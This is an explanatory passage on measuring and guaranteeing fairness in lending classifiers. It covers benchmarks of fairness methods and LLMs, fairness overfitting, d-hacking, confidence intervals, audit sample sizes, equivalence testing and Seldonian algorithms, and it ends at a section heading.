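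Wilms and Heitz also compared group thresholds with PF-SMG on Adult, using 5,000 training records and 40,222 test records. PF-SMG is an in-processing method that produces a range of trade-offs between accuracy and the demographic parity gap. Wilms and Heitz trained a logistic regression without the sensitive attribute, then tried 10,000 combinations of group thresholds. The best combinations clearly beat PF-SMG, but the comparison was uneven. The thresholds used the sensitive attribute, while PF-SMG did not, and the best combinations were picked on the test records. PF-SMG was also less accurate even where neither method gave any weight to fairness, so part of its deficit came from a weaker base classifier. Unprocessing PF-SMG would have separated that part from the rest.

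At a gap of 0.05, PF-SMG had learned to apply something close to a lower threshold for one group and a higher threshold for the other, although it could infer people's groups only from other features. Wilms and Heitz ask whether the law should treat such a classifier differently from one that openly uses different thresholds, since the two make similar decisions.

### When the training data are synthetic

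*Where to Intervene?* tests fairness methods on artificial data generated with differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise so that no single person's record has much effect on the output. A lender that can't share its real records might release data like this instead. These conditions should be harder for post-processing, because the noise makes scores less accurate, which weakens the theoretical case for adjusting them.

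The benchmark covers Adult, COMPAS, census incomes in Utah and an artificial dataset with built-in bias. It combines three learners with three pre-processing, two in-processing and three post-processing methods at 12 privacy levels, and repeats each experiment 20 times. The models are trained on synthetic records, but the final results are measured on real held-out records.

Each result gets a score for its distance from perfect prediction and a gap of zero, weighted equally. For selection rates and true positive rates, post-processing came closer to this ideal than pre-processing in 72.8% of 11,088 pairings, and closer than in-processing in 79.2%. This agrees with Cruz and Hardt about the best stage to intervene, but the result is weaker because post-processing lost at least a fifth of the time.

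The comparison doesn't set a tolerance for unfairness. An in-processing method that preserves accuracy but removes little unfairness scores badly, though a lender with a loose tolerance might prefer it. The benchmark also represents each stage by its method that scored best on the test data. For post-processing, the only candidates are reject-option classification and equalized-odds adjustment, without the less reliable calibrated version.

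Post-processing had another possible advantage, because it tuned its adjustments on real records while the other methods had only synthetic ones. Repeating the experiment with privacy-protected tuning data didn't change the overall conclusion. The results depended more on the choice of metric. Compared with using no fairness method on the synthetic data, the fairness methods reduced the gap in true positive rates between the groups by an average of 12 points but increased the gap in overall accuracy by 2 points.

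### Language models against established methods

Some developers now give a language model a written description of each person and ask it to make the decision. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with eight established fairness methods on six tasks from Adult, COMPAS and a dataset of 30,000 credit-card customers. They used 80% of the records for training and 20% for testing, and repeated each experiment three times with different splits. They gave the language model, GPT-4o-mini, 16 labelled examples in its instructions, and tested eight techniques for choosing or altering those examples that were intended to make it fairer.

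The established methods had fairness gaps 48% to 60% smaller on average, depending on the metric, and accuracy 11% higher. Their advantage was statistically significant in 13 of 18 comparisons of fairness and 20 of 24 of predictive performance. Li and colleagues also tried four stronger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only on the Adult dataset, where they didn't reverse the result. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the study can't show how current ones would perform.

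The results for Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute, also show why it is hard to rank the established methods:

| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 84.9% | 18.1 points | 9.6 points |
| Correlation tuning (pre-processing) | 84.5% | 13.3 points | 2.8 points |
| Adversarial debiasing (in-processing) | 84.1% | 4.8 points | 21.8 points |
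| Equalized-odds adjustment (post-processing) | 82.6% | 10.5 points | 3.7 points |
| Reject option (post-processing) | 77.6% | 3.6 points | 15.7 points |
| Language model, average of eight techniques | 78.5% | 15.4 points | 10.3 points |

The two post-processing methods are the least accurate of the established methods. This seems to contradict Cruz and Hardt, but the methods leave different amounts of unfairness, so these figures don't show which would be more accurate at the same level of unfairness. For example, correlation tuning is 1.9 points more accurate than the equalized-odds adjustment, but its average difference in error rates is 3.7 points, compared with 2.6 for the adjustment.

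Adversarial debiasing and the reject option end up with similar demographic parity gaps, but adversarial debiasing is 6.5 points more accurate. This is evidence against the reject option, which moves both groups' cutoffs by the same amount, but not against thresholds chosen separately for each group. The equalized-odds adjustment is also a weaker method than the one Cruz and Hardt tested, because it randomly changes yes-or-no decisions instead of using the scores. Post-processing methods vary widely in quality, so a ranking of the three stages can mislead.

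Li and colleagues also trained two small language models on the full training data instead of showing them 16 examples, which improved the results a lot. The trained models were significantly better than the established methods in 9 of 24 comparisons of predictive performance, but in none of the 18 comparisons of fairness. Each training run cost $8.32 on average and took about an hour.

Without any fairness method, the trained GPT-4o-mini was 87.1% accurate on Adult, while the four conventional learners averaged 84.9%. By Cruz and Hardt's reasoning, a more accurate model is a better starting point for group thresholds if it can supply scores. Li and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o-mini with group thresholds. They also left out boosted trees, the strongest learners in Cruz and Hardt's experiments, so a better conventional model might match or beat GPT-4o-mini's accuracy.

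Comparing whole accuracy-fairness curves is one way to avoid mismatched tolerances. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) runs each method over its full range of settings and uses two measures, one that rewards good combinations of accuracy and fairness and another that penalises bad ones. A method that works well at some settings and fails at others does well on the first measure and badly on the second, whereas a single result at a favourable setting would hide the failures.

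### What a lender can learn from a ranking

A ranking on held-out data is useful evidence of which method would do better on more people from the same source, provided the sample is large and the difference between methods exceeds the random error. For a lender with tabular data that wants equalized odds and is allowed to use each applicant's group, the evidence favours training several models, keeping the one with the most accurate scores, and setting a threshold for each group so that equalized odds holds within the chosen tolerance. A lender that can't use the group at decision time has to choose among the remaining methods, and no study here settles which of them is best.

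The ranking of methods can change with the dataset. In the tests by Li and colleagues, adversarial debiasing reduced the demographic parity gap between the sexes from 18.1 to 4.8 points on Adult, but raised it from 28.4 to 34.8 points on COMPAS. On the credit-card data, the gap between the sexes was only 2.1 points, and the reject option increased it to 2.7. A lender therefore has to run the comparison on its own records, and even then a different random split of those records can change the ranking.

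A ranking also doesn't show whether the winner is fair enough, because the best of eight methods may still leave a large gap. If the lender chooses the winner by its test results, those results will tend to make it look better than it is, since part of its lead may be luck. To estimate the gap of the classifier it will use, the lender needs records that it didn't use to make the choice.

A ranking also can't show how the methods would do on a different population, such as applicants in another state or a later year. Cruz and Hardt took the training and test records for their ten census tasks from the same 2018 survey. Even changing the mix of people in the test sample can greatly change measured fairness. Earlier studies of language models had reported good fairness on test samples balanced by group and label. When Li and colleagues tested the same techniques on Adult records in their natural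 proportions, the demographic parity gap was on average 138% larger.

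## Why can fairness achieved in training fail on new people from the same population?

Even if the lender's next applicants come from the same population as its 1,000 training records, a classifier with no gap on those records can have one among the new applicants, for three reasons. Rates in a small group are noisy, a flexible model can satisfy the fairness constraint by fitting the particular people in the records, and a developer who tries many models tends to pick one that looks fair on those records by chance. The fairness generalization gap is the difference between a classifier's unfairness in the population and its unfairness on the training sample.

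### Noise in small groups

The lender achieved equal opportunity by lowering group B's threshold to 0.40. The classifier then approved 288 of A's 360 repayers and 128 of B's 160, which is 80% in each group. Both percentages are estimates of the population's rates. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the truth, is √(TPR × (1 − TPR)/k) for a true positive rate (TPR) based on k repayers. That gives 0.021 for group A, 0.032 for group B and 0.038 for the difference between them. The gap in the sample is zero, but a population gap of 4 points in either direction would not be surprising.

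More records from group A barely help. If the file held only 16 repayers from group B, the standard error of B's true positive rate alone would be 0.10, no matter how many people from A it contained. Small groups are a bigger problem for equalized odds than for demographic parity because equalized odds splits each group again by label. The lender estimates B's selection rate from 400 people, but B's true positive rate from only the 160 who repaid.

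In very small samples, exact equality isn't a sensible aim. Woodworth and colleagues give the example of two people with a certain label in one group and three in the other. The possible approval rates are 0, 1/2 and 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in the second, so a classifier that doesn't randomize can equalize the rates only by approving all five people or none.

### A model that memorises its way to parity

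This kind of noise affects even a simple rule with one adjustable threshold. A flexible model can do worse because it can fit individual training records as special cases.

The lender's original classifier approved 60% of group A and 36% of group B, so equal approval rates of 60% would require 96 more approvals in group B. A large neural network could learn to recognise 96 particular people by their exact combination of income, postcode and employer. It could approve the 64 repayers that the original classifier refused, plus 32 defaulters. The gap in approval rates then disappears on the training sample, and errors fall from 256 to 224. New applicants don't match the memorised combinations, so the network classifies them as the original classifier did and the gap returns to 0.24.

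In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) deliberately used neural networks that were more complex than the COMPAS data needed. They constrained training so that no group's true positive rate could exceed the overall rate by more than 5 points. The networks stayed within this limit by half a point on the training records, but exceeded it by 3.8 points on average on the test records. Networks trained without the constraint exceeded the limit by only 0.4 points on the training records and by 4.6 points on the test records. The constraint therefore had almost nothing to correct during training, and it reduced the violation on new people by less than a point.

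### Picking the fairest of many models

Suppose the lender trains 100 classifiers with different settings and measures each one's gap on 500 held-out applicants. Every classifier has a true gap of 0.10, and the measurements have independent errors with a standard error of 0.044, about right for a sample of that size. The lowest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5 standard errors below zero, so the smallest measured gap averages about 0.10 − 2.5 × 0.044 = −0.01. The lender would believe that the classifier with this gap was fair, although its true gap is 0.10, like all the others.

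A real search is usually less misleading. Errors in gaps measured on the same 500 people tend to be correlated, and if the correlation were 0.75, the smallest measured gap would average about 0.045. Models also differ in their true gaps, so a search can find one that really is fairer. If the true gaps were spread around 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the errors were independent again, the selected model's true gap would average about 0.08, which is an improvement but a much smaller one than the measured improvement.

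In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) named this problem after p-hacking, the practice of trying many analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. The D stands for discrimination, and the hacking can be deliberate or accidental. They used two datasets, Boston mortgage applications and the German credit data, and trained four kinds of model to reduce the demographic parity gap between the sexes, using ten random splits into training and test records. They then picked the split on which logistic regression looked best.

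| Model | Mortgages, average gap | Mortgages, chosen split | German credit, average gap | German credit, chosen split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1 points | 6.7 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| Decision tree | 10.6 points | 12.8 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| Random forest | 9.5 points | 10.9 | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 points | 8.4 | 8.1 | 5.0 |

On the mortgage data, logistic regression was on average about twice as unfair as the others, yet a lender that looked only at the chosen split would have picked it as the fairest. On the German data, the four averages are so close that logistic regression's apparent lead is probably luck.

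A developer can also search among definitions of fairness. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes the practice of reporting only the metrics or sensitive attributes on which a classifier does well. Hort and colleagues counted 109 metrics that researchers had used, so a developer has many to choose from.

These risks are not a reason to stop searching for fairer models. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Kim and colleagues, 2024) proposes a legal duty to make a reasonable search for a less discriminatory model before using one. But a firm that searches harder is also more likely to find a model that looks fair only by chance. *D-Hacking* recommends, among other things, recording every analysis and registering the planned fairness tests in advance, so that outsiders can see how many attempts preceded the reported one.

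### Different splits and different seeds

In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) benchmarked several fairness methods on five datasets, including Adult, German credit and two versions of COMPAS. They split each dataset at random ten times, using two thirds of the records for training and one third for testing. A single method's measured fairness varied surprisingly from split to split, and they concluded that fairness methods might be more brittle than people had thought. On Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute, the covariance constraint seemed to offer the best balance of accuracy and fairness, but its disparate impact ratio varied so much that they were reluctant to prefer it. They recommend that researchers always report results over several splits.

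A new split changes both the classifier and the people used to test it, so we can't tell from these results whether the variation comes from training that is sensitive to the sample or from noisy measurement. The smallest dataset had only 118 people, which leaves about 39 for testing, so measurement noise alone could cause large swings in its results.

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, removed one of these sources by keeping the split fixed. They trained neural networks 50 times on the census income task and measured the differences in error rates between the sexes. A neural network starts from random weights and processes the training records in random order, both determined by a number called the seed. Overall performance hardly changed from run to run, but fairness varied widely. It also varied under reweighing and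 two other fairness methods.

Most of the variation in fairness came from the order of the records. When runs shared an order but had different starting weights, their fairness rose and fell together during training, with an average correlation of 0.94. When they shared starting weights but not the order, the correlation was 0.04. The most recent updates have the most influence, and predictions for under-represented groups are the easiest to shift. Ganesh and colleagues could raise or lower the fairness gap by choosing the order for one pass through the data, with little effect on overall accuracy. A developer who retrains with new seeds can therefore produce many candidates that look equally accurate but have different gaps, and can easily introduce selection effects by accident.

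How fairness methods compare also depends on their training settings. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (Ganesh, Gohar and colleagues, 2024) tested seven in-processing methods with different seeds, batch sizes, learning rates and network designs. An earlier benchmark had used a single setting and ranked HSIC best overall. On the Adult dataset, other methods matched or beat HSIC under other settings, and most methods were competitive when each used its own best settings.

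Fairness methods can also make decisions about individuals less stable. Among ordinary models of similar accuracy on the Adult dataset, 17% of people got different predictions depending on the model. With the seven fairness methods, the share was between 28% and 47%.

### Measuring fairness overfitting

Overfitting usually means that a model is more accurate on its training records than on new ones. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, study the equivalent for fairness. For demographic parity they measure a model's unfairness on a sample S as

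U(w, S) = |Σ f(w, x_i)/(n₀ + 2) − Σ f(w, x_i)/(n₁ + 2)|

The first sum runs over group 0 and the second over group 1. Here w is the trained model, f is its output for one person (between 0 and 1), and n₀ and n₁ are the group sizes. The 2s prevent division by zero when a group is empty. The fairness generalization gap is the average of U on a fresh sample of the same size minus its average on the training sample.

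Because U is an absolute value, even a perfectly fair classifier scores above zero on a fresh sample. A classifier that approves 60% of both groups in the population would show an average gap of about 0.025 in samples of 1,000 new applicants to the lender. The definition therefore doesn't separate noise in small groups from memorisation.

Laakom and colleagues trained neural networks on COMPAS and Adult, with sex or race as the sensitive attribute. For each training size n, they drew 21 samples of 2n records and split each in half in 50 different ways, training on one half and testing on the other, so each point in their graphs averages 1,050 runs. They compared ordinary training with the prejudice remover and two other penalties for demographic parity. DiffDP penalises the difference between the groups' average outputs, and HSIC penalises a general measure of statistical dependence between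 output and group. They also tested two methods for equalized odds and equal opportunity.

On COMPAS, every method compared for demographic parity overfitted, including ordinary training, and the overfitting was worst when there were few records. Some fairness methods had a slightly smaller generalization gap than ordinary training, but others had a larger one, in some cases twice as large.

A fairness method can double the generalization gap and still make a classifier much fairer to new people. Suppose ordinary training gives a fairness gap of 0.20 on the training sample and 0.22 on new people, while a fairness method gives 0.01 and 0.05. The generalization gap doubles from 0.02 to 0.04, but the fairness gap on new people falls from 0.22 to 0.05. The lender can, however, rely less on training figures that the training has optimised.

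More training data shrinks only the part of the gap that comes from overfitting and noise. On COMPAS, DiffDP's test gap between the sexes fell from 0.056 with 250 training records to 0.026 with 2,500. HSIC's gap stayed at about 0.10, which suggests that its penalty left a real gap.

### What limits the generalization gap

Laakom and colleagues also prove upper limits on the gap. The simplest version for demographic parity is

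generalization gap ≤ √((n/2) × E[(1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2))²] × I(W; V))

The last factor is the mutual information between the trained model W and the features and groups V of its training records. It measures how much someone who saw only the finished model could learn about the people it was trained on. A model that ignored its training data would have zero mutual information with it and no generalization gap. V excludes labels because demographic parity doesn't use them.

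The middle factor reflects how much one person can change the measured gap, and it depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. With the lender's 600 and 400 applicants, the limit is about 0.093 × √I. With 950 people in group A and 50 in group B, it would be 0.45 × √I, nearly five times as high for the same I.

For equalized odds, the smallest combination of group and label takes over:

generalization gap ≤ √(2n × E[1/(n_min + 2)²] × I(W; Z))

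Z now includes the labels, and the unfairness measure adds the differences in true and false positive rates. The lender's smallest combination of group and label is group B's 160 repayers, which gives 0.28 × √I, with a coefficient three times the one for demographic parity.

These limits are often too loose to use. The lender's limit for demographic parity exceeds 1, the largest gap possible, once the model holds more than about 116 nats (167 bits) of information about its 1,000 records, and a network that memorises can hold far more. Laakom and colleagues therefore derive tighter versions. They imagine pairs of records, with a coin toss deciding which of each pair goes into training, and measure how much the model's fairness results reveal about the tosses. In the experiments, this limit closely followed the measured generalization gap. But estimating it takes many retrainings, and it covers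 the average over possible training samples, so a lender could use it to understand overfitting but not to certify the particular model it is about to use.

Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, give a condition for parity on the training sample to carry over to the population. If the model holds at most κ nats of information about its training records' features and groups, then

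average |population gap − sample gap| ≤ (1/p₀ + 1/p₁) × √((κ + ln 2)/(2n))

where p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares of the population. Parity carries over as n grows, provided that κ grows more slowly than n and neither group's share shrinks towards zero. With the lender's group shares and κ = 10, the limit is 0.30 for 1,000 records and 0.03 for 100,000. (The sample gap here uses the true group shares. Using the sample's own counts adds some further error.)

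The theorem limits the information a model contains about both people's sensitive attribute and their other features. Limiting only the first isn't enough, because a model could contain no information about anyone's group and still memorise their other features.

The theorem also covers developers who look at the same data repeatedly. Each update, check or decision to stop adds to κ if it depends on the data, and the limit holds for whichever model the developer selects. In the example with 100 classifiers, the choice of a winner can reveal at most ln 100 = 4.6 nats about the 500 applicants used to compare them. The theorem then limits the average error to 0.30, which is correct but three times the error of about 0.10 that luck produced in the example.

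### How many records a guarantee takes

The population guarantee that Agarwal and colleagues give for the reductions method includes a term for sampling error. Cotter and colleagues analyse essentially the same algorithm and give the sampling term for n records as a constant times

R_n + √(ln(1/δ)/n)

Here δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. R_n is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best-fitting model of the chosen kind could match n random coin flips. It is high for a network that can memorise n records. For simple models it typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the sampling term takes four times as many records.

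Woodworth and colleagues remove model complexity from the fairness guarantee by adding post-processing on the second half of the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the larger of the final differences in true and false positive rates is at most a constant times

√(ln(1/δ)/(n × P_min))

where P_min is the population share of the rarest combination of group and label. The post-processing step chooses only four probabilities, so it has little room to overfit, however complex the first model was. Complexity still affects accuracy. To come within ε of the error rate of the best fair classifier of the chosen kind, with a gap of at most α, the method needs a number of records on the order of

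(D/ε² + 1/α²)/P_min

where D is the VC dimension, another measure of a model's flexibility. For the lender, P_min is 0.16, the share of group B's repayers. If they made up 1.6% of applicants, the lender would need ten times as many records for the same guarantee.

Woodworth and colleagues show why the second step matters by constructing a case in which unfairness after the first step alone grows with the number of candidate classifiers. But the guarantee depends on the first step finding the classifier with the fewest mistakes under the fairness constraint. This is computationally intractable for almost any interesting kind of model, so real software approximates it.

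### Balanced batches

Neural networks train on small batches of records, so a fairness penalty calculated on one batch may rest on very few people from the smaller group. Laakom and colleagues tried drawing half of each batch from each group. This would change little for the lender, because a typical batch of 100 would go from 60 and 40 people to 50 and 50, and the sum 1/n₀ + 1/n₁ would fall only from 0.042 to 0.040. If group B made up a tenth of the records, the sum would fall from 0.111 to 0.040.

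On COMPAS with 2,500 training records, balanced batches reduced the test gap between the sexes from 0.026 to 0.003 for DiffDP and from 0.098 to 0.008 for HSIC. The prejudice remover's gap fell much less, from 0.136 to 0.126. On Adult with 20,000 records, DiffDP's gap between the sexes fell from 0.038 to 0.020.

Laakom and colleagues take these results as support for their theory, but better generalization may not be the whole explanation. A test gap also falls if the penalty works better during training. That seems to explain HSIC's large improvement, since ten times as much data had hardly changed its gap. Balancing takes little effort and is worth trying in either case, but it adds no new people from the smaller group, so it can't remove the noise that comes from having few of them.

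### Training on one sample and enforcing fairness on another

In the reductions method, a learner picks the classifier and an opponent sets the penalties, both using the same records. Cotter and colleagues target memorisation directly by giving the learner one half of the data and the opponent the other. A classifier that achieves parity by memorising 96 people in the learner's half still shows a gap in the opponent's half, so the penalty keeps rising until the learner finds a pattern that holds for both.

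In the theoretical version, the difference between the constraint violation on the opponent's half and in the population depends on the number of records in that half and, more weakly, on the number of constraints, but not on the model's complexity. This is because the opponent adjusts only one penalty for each constraint. These guarantees don't cover the simpler, faster algorithms used in the experiments.

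The experiments used four datasets and averaged results over 100 random divisions of the training records. The table shows how far the classifiers broke their most violated constraint on test records. A negative number means they met every constraint by some margin.

| Dataset | Violation, one dataset | Violation, two datasets | Error, one dataset | Error, two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 2.2 points | −0.8 points | 17.3% | 19.9% |
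| Business listings | 7.3 points | 7.2 points | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| Adult | 1.1 points | 0.5 points | 15.6% | 16.9% |
| COMPAS | 3.8 points | 0.4 points | 35.3% | 37.8% |

On three of the four datasets, the two-dataset version met the constraints or came much closer to meeting them, but it made more errors because the learner had only half the records. It didn't help on the fourth, a set of business listings where the task was to decide whether two descriptions referred to the same firm. The classifiers there already broke the constraints on the training data, so better generalization alone couldn't have been enough. In a separate test on simulated data, the benefit was greatest for the most complex networks and smallest for linear models, as expected if the method works by preventing memorization.

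The two-dataset method did less well in a later comparison. *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (2023) tested it on Adult with a demographic parity constraint. The method met the constraint only marginally more often than ordinary constrained training, and its error rate varied more. The paper also proposes its own method, which lets the user choose how often the constraint should hold. In the tests, the constraint held at the chosen frequencies, which ranged from 60% to 95%.

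## How much can a held-out sample prove about fairness?

Measuring fairness on new applicants avoids the bias of reusing the training records, but the result is still an estimate from a limited number of people. Suppose the lender tests the equalized-odds correction that randomly changes some yes-or-no decisions on 1,000 new applicants with the same make-up as before. The classifier approves 61.5% of repayers in each group. The measured gap is zero, but this result is consistent with a population gap of up to 9 percentage points in either direction.

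### Intervals for fairness metrics

That range is a 95% confidence interval, which the lender calculates as

gap ± 1.96 × √(TPR_A × (1 − TPR_A)/k_A + TPR_B × (1 − TPR_B)/k_B)

Here k_A and k_B are the numbers of repayers tested, 360 and 160. The square root is the standard error, 0.046, so the interval is 0 ± 0.09. If the lender repeated the test on many fresh samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the population gap.

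The interval's width shrinks only with the square root of the number of repayers, so narrowing it to ±0.02 takes about 4,550 repayers in each group. Since only 40% of group B would repay, the lender would need about 11,400 applicants from that group alone. A real lender could measure only the demographic parity gap this way, since it has no labels for the people it refused.

*Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018) derives a similar interval for the disparate impact ratio. The corrected classifier's ratio of 0.83 seems to pass the 80 percent rule, but with 1,000 applicants the interval runs from about 0.71 to 0.96, so we can't tell from the test whether the population ratio is above 0.8.

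These intervals assume that errors in a measured rate follow a bell curve, which is approximately true in large samples. Hoeffding's inequality needs only independent observations within known limits, and it holds for samples of any size. For k people, the chance that a measured rate is off by more than t is at most 2 × exp(−2kt²).

To bound the demographic parity gap with 95% confidence, the lender can allow a 2.5% chance of error in each group's bound. The margins are then ±0.060 for group A's 600 applicants and ±0.074 for group B's 400, which add up to about ±0.13 for the gap. The bell-curve approximation gives ±0.06. Some of the extra width comes from adding two separate worst cases. Applying the inequality directly to the difference between the rates gives ±0.09. Separate bounds are still useful because the lender can combine them for other metrics, including ratios.

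### Small groups

The bell-curve approximation can fail badly in small groups. If a classifier approved all five members of a group, the formula would give a selection rate of 100% with no uncertainty. The bootstrap, a popular alternative, has the same flaw. It redraws the sample many times with replacement and takes the middle 95% of the results, but every redraw of these five people also gives 100%.

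*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) switches to a Bayesian interval when either the group or the rest of the sample has fewer than 30 approvals or fewer than 30 refusals. The default method first treats all selection rates as equally likely, then updates this assumption with the observed counts. For the group of five, it gives a range from 54% to nearly 100%.

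A group can be too small for a test to detect any disadvantage. If a classifier refuses half of all people, it must refuse at least nine members of a group of ten before the difference is significant. If it refuses 90% of all people, the group needs at least 35 members, and in a group of exactly 35 the classifier must refuse everyone.

*Fairness Theatre* (2026), an evaluation of fairness methods for vendor-controlled early-warning systems, has only 42 people from one group in its test set. For a group that size, the interval around a selection rate of 50% would be about ±0.15. The bootstrap keeps each method's learned settings fixed, so its intervals apply only to those finished classifiers. A lender that retrains its classifier, even on the same records, needs to measure the gap between groups again.

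*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) recommends reporting an interval for each group instead of only a difference or ratio. It also warns that standard measures of calibration error are higher for smaller groups even when the scores are equally well calibrated.

### Planning an audit

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of people an auditor needs:

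n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ_A²/p + σ_B²/(1 − p))/(τ − U)²

The first factor corresponds to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a violation. U is the largest tolerable gap, τ is the gap the auditor expects to find, and p is the share of the sample from group A. For true positive rates, each group's σ² is TPR × (1 − TPR) divided by its base rate.

The lender's original classifier had true positive rates of 0.80 and 0.60. To show that this gap exceeds a tolerance of 0.10, an auditor would need about 1,530 applicants in their natural proportions. The best design samples each group in proportion to its σ, here 40% from group A and 60% from group B, and reduces the total to about 1,310. A tolerance of 0.15 would require four times as many people, because the expected gap would exceed it by 0.05 instead of 0.10.

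Singh and colleagues found that auditing an income classifier for a gap in true positive rates required data on about 1.6 times as many people as auditing it for demographic parity.

### Why "no significant difference" is not a pass

A common audit passes a classifier if its gap doesn't differ significantly from zero. A classifier with a real gap is therefore more likely to pass when the sample is small. With only 100 applicants, the test would miss the original classifier's 20-point gap in true positive rates about 70% of the time. With a million applicants, a gap of half a percentage point would usually be significant, although it might be too small to matter.

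Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, instead recommend equivalence testing, a method from drug regulation. The test starts from the assumption that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance, and a classifier passes only if the data reject this. In practice, the lender calculates a 90% interval, which amounts to a separate 5% test at each end of the tolerance range. There are three possible results:

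- Pass: the whole interval lies within the tolerance.
- Fail: the whole interval lies outside it.
- Insufficient information: the interval crosses a limit.

The 90% interval for the corrected classifier is ±0.076. The classifier passes at a tolerance of 0.10, but at 0.05 the result is "insufficient information". Even if the population gap were exactly zero, the lender would need about 7,300 applicants for an 80% chance of passing at 0.05.

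A test's starting assumption determines who benefits when the data are inconclusive. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) assumes that the gap is within the tolerance until the data show otherwise, which protects firms from false accusations. Singh and colleagues consider this suitable for external audits, while a firm checking its own model might prefer the opposite assumption, because rejecting it would let the firm conclude that the model is fair. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) offers one procedure for certifying violations, which limits false accusations, and another for screening, which prioritizes missing fewer violations.

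A test can also miss discrimination because its standard error is wrong. Huang and Hooker examined premiums that 34 Illinois car insurers quoted for the same driver profile. After adjustment for risk, premiums were $34 to $158 a year higher in mostly non-white zip codes, and every insurer failed the equivalence test.

Huang and Hooker also tested for proxy discrimination, in which a pricing factor partly stands in for race. They estimated the factor's effect on price with and without race in the model and checked whether the effect changed. The usual formula treats the two estimates as independent, although both come from the same prices, and it flagged no insurers. The corrected formula found a significant change for all 34 insurers, and the change exceeded the chosen minimum of 10% for 16. The data describe zip codes, not individual customers, and the industry disputes the measure of risk,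 so Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration of the method.

### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, build a fairness test into the training algorithm. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user chooses a measure g that is zero or less when a classifier is acceptable, and a maximum failure probability δ. An algorithm a that receives data D must then satisfy

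P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

For demographic parity with a tolerance of 0.15, g is the size of the gap minus 0.15. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Split the data, for instance with 20% for choosing a classifier and 80% for testing it.
2. Use the smaller part to find the most accurate classifier that is likely to pass the test. One version doubles the expected margin of error at this step, so that it proposes fewer classifiers that then fail.
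3. Run a safety test on the untouched part by calculating an upper confidence limit for g.
4. Return the classifier if that limit is zero or less. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

With 1,000 records, the lender would test its candidate on about 480 people from group A and 320 from group B. Suppose the gap in this sample is 0.02. Separate Hoeffding bounds for the two groups add a margin of 0.15, so the upper limit is 0.17 and the algorithm returns no solution. Student's t-test, which relies on the bell-curve approximation, adds only about 0.11, so the upper limit is 0.13 and the candidate passes. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if its guarantee depends on an approximation like this.

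The guarantee limits how often the algorithm returns an unfair classifier across all the datasets it might receive, but it doesn't limit the share of returned classifiers that are unfair. If every candidate were slightly more unfair than the tolerance allows, up to 5% would still pass by chance, and every classifier returned would be unfair. The guarantee also applies only to the population the data came from, although later versions allow for some changes in that population.

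### Results, and the cost in data and refusals

Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on records of 43,303 students in Brazil, predicting university grades from nine entrance exams. They measured unfairness as the difference between the sexes in average prediction error. Three ordinary methods overpredicted men's grades relative to women's by 0.27 or 0.28 points on a four-point scale. A quasi-Seldonian algorithm with a tolerance of 0.05 reduced the difference to 0.03 but made prediction errors slightly larger overall. A fairness penalty without a safety test left a difference of 0.26 at one weight and 0.04 at a weight ten times as large, so it worked only if the user chose the right weight.

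The algorithm returned a solution in all 43,303 runs, each leaving out a different student. But any two runs shared almost all their training data, so the result is weak evidence of how often the algorithm would fail on a new dataset.

A second experiment tested the guarantee more directly, using classifiers that predicted whether a student's average grade would be at least 3.0. It applied five fairness criteria, with tolerances such as 0.15 for demographic parity and 0.2 for equal opportunity. For each training set size, Thomas and colleagues ran 250 trials on randomly drawn records. The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms broke the fairness limit in fewer than 5% of trials for every criterion and size. The reductions method and the covariance constraint each broke the limit for at least one criterion. With small training sets, they often did so even for the criteria they target.

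The comparison was somewhat uneven because the Seldonian algorithms were allowed to return no classifier, while the other algorithms always returned one. In some cases the Seldonian algorithms returned few classifiers, or less accurate ones.

Strict bounds also require a lot of data. In a simulated hiring problem, the Hoeffding version needed about 300,000 records to return a solution more than half the time, while the t-test version needed about 10,000. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) seeks a similar guarantee for any classifier trained on a learned representation. It acknowledges that it may be impossible for a useful algorithm to provide one if the tolerance, the failure probability and the dataset are all very small.

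An algorithm that always returned "No Solution Found" would satisfy the guarantee, so users need to know how often an algorithm returns a solution as well as how often it fails. Thomas and colleagues think refusals are usually acceptable when the user can fall back on an existing way of making decisions. The lender would fall back on the original classifier, which has a gap of 0.24, so a refusal leaves the unfairness in place until the lender collects more data.

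### Fair by race and by sex, but unfair to both combined

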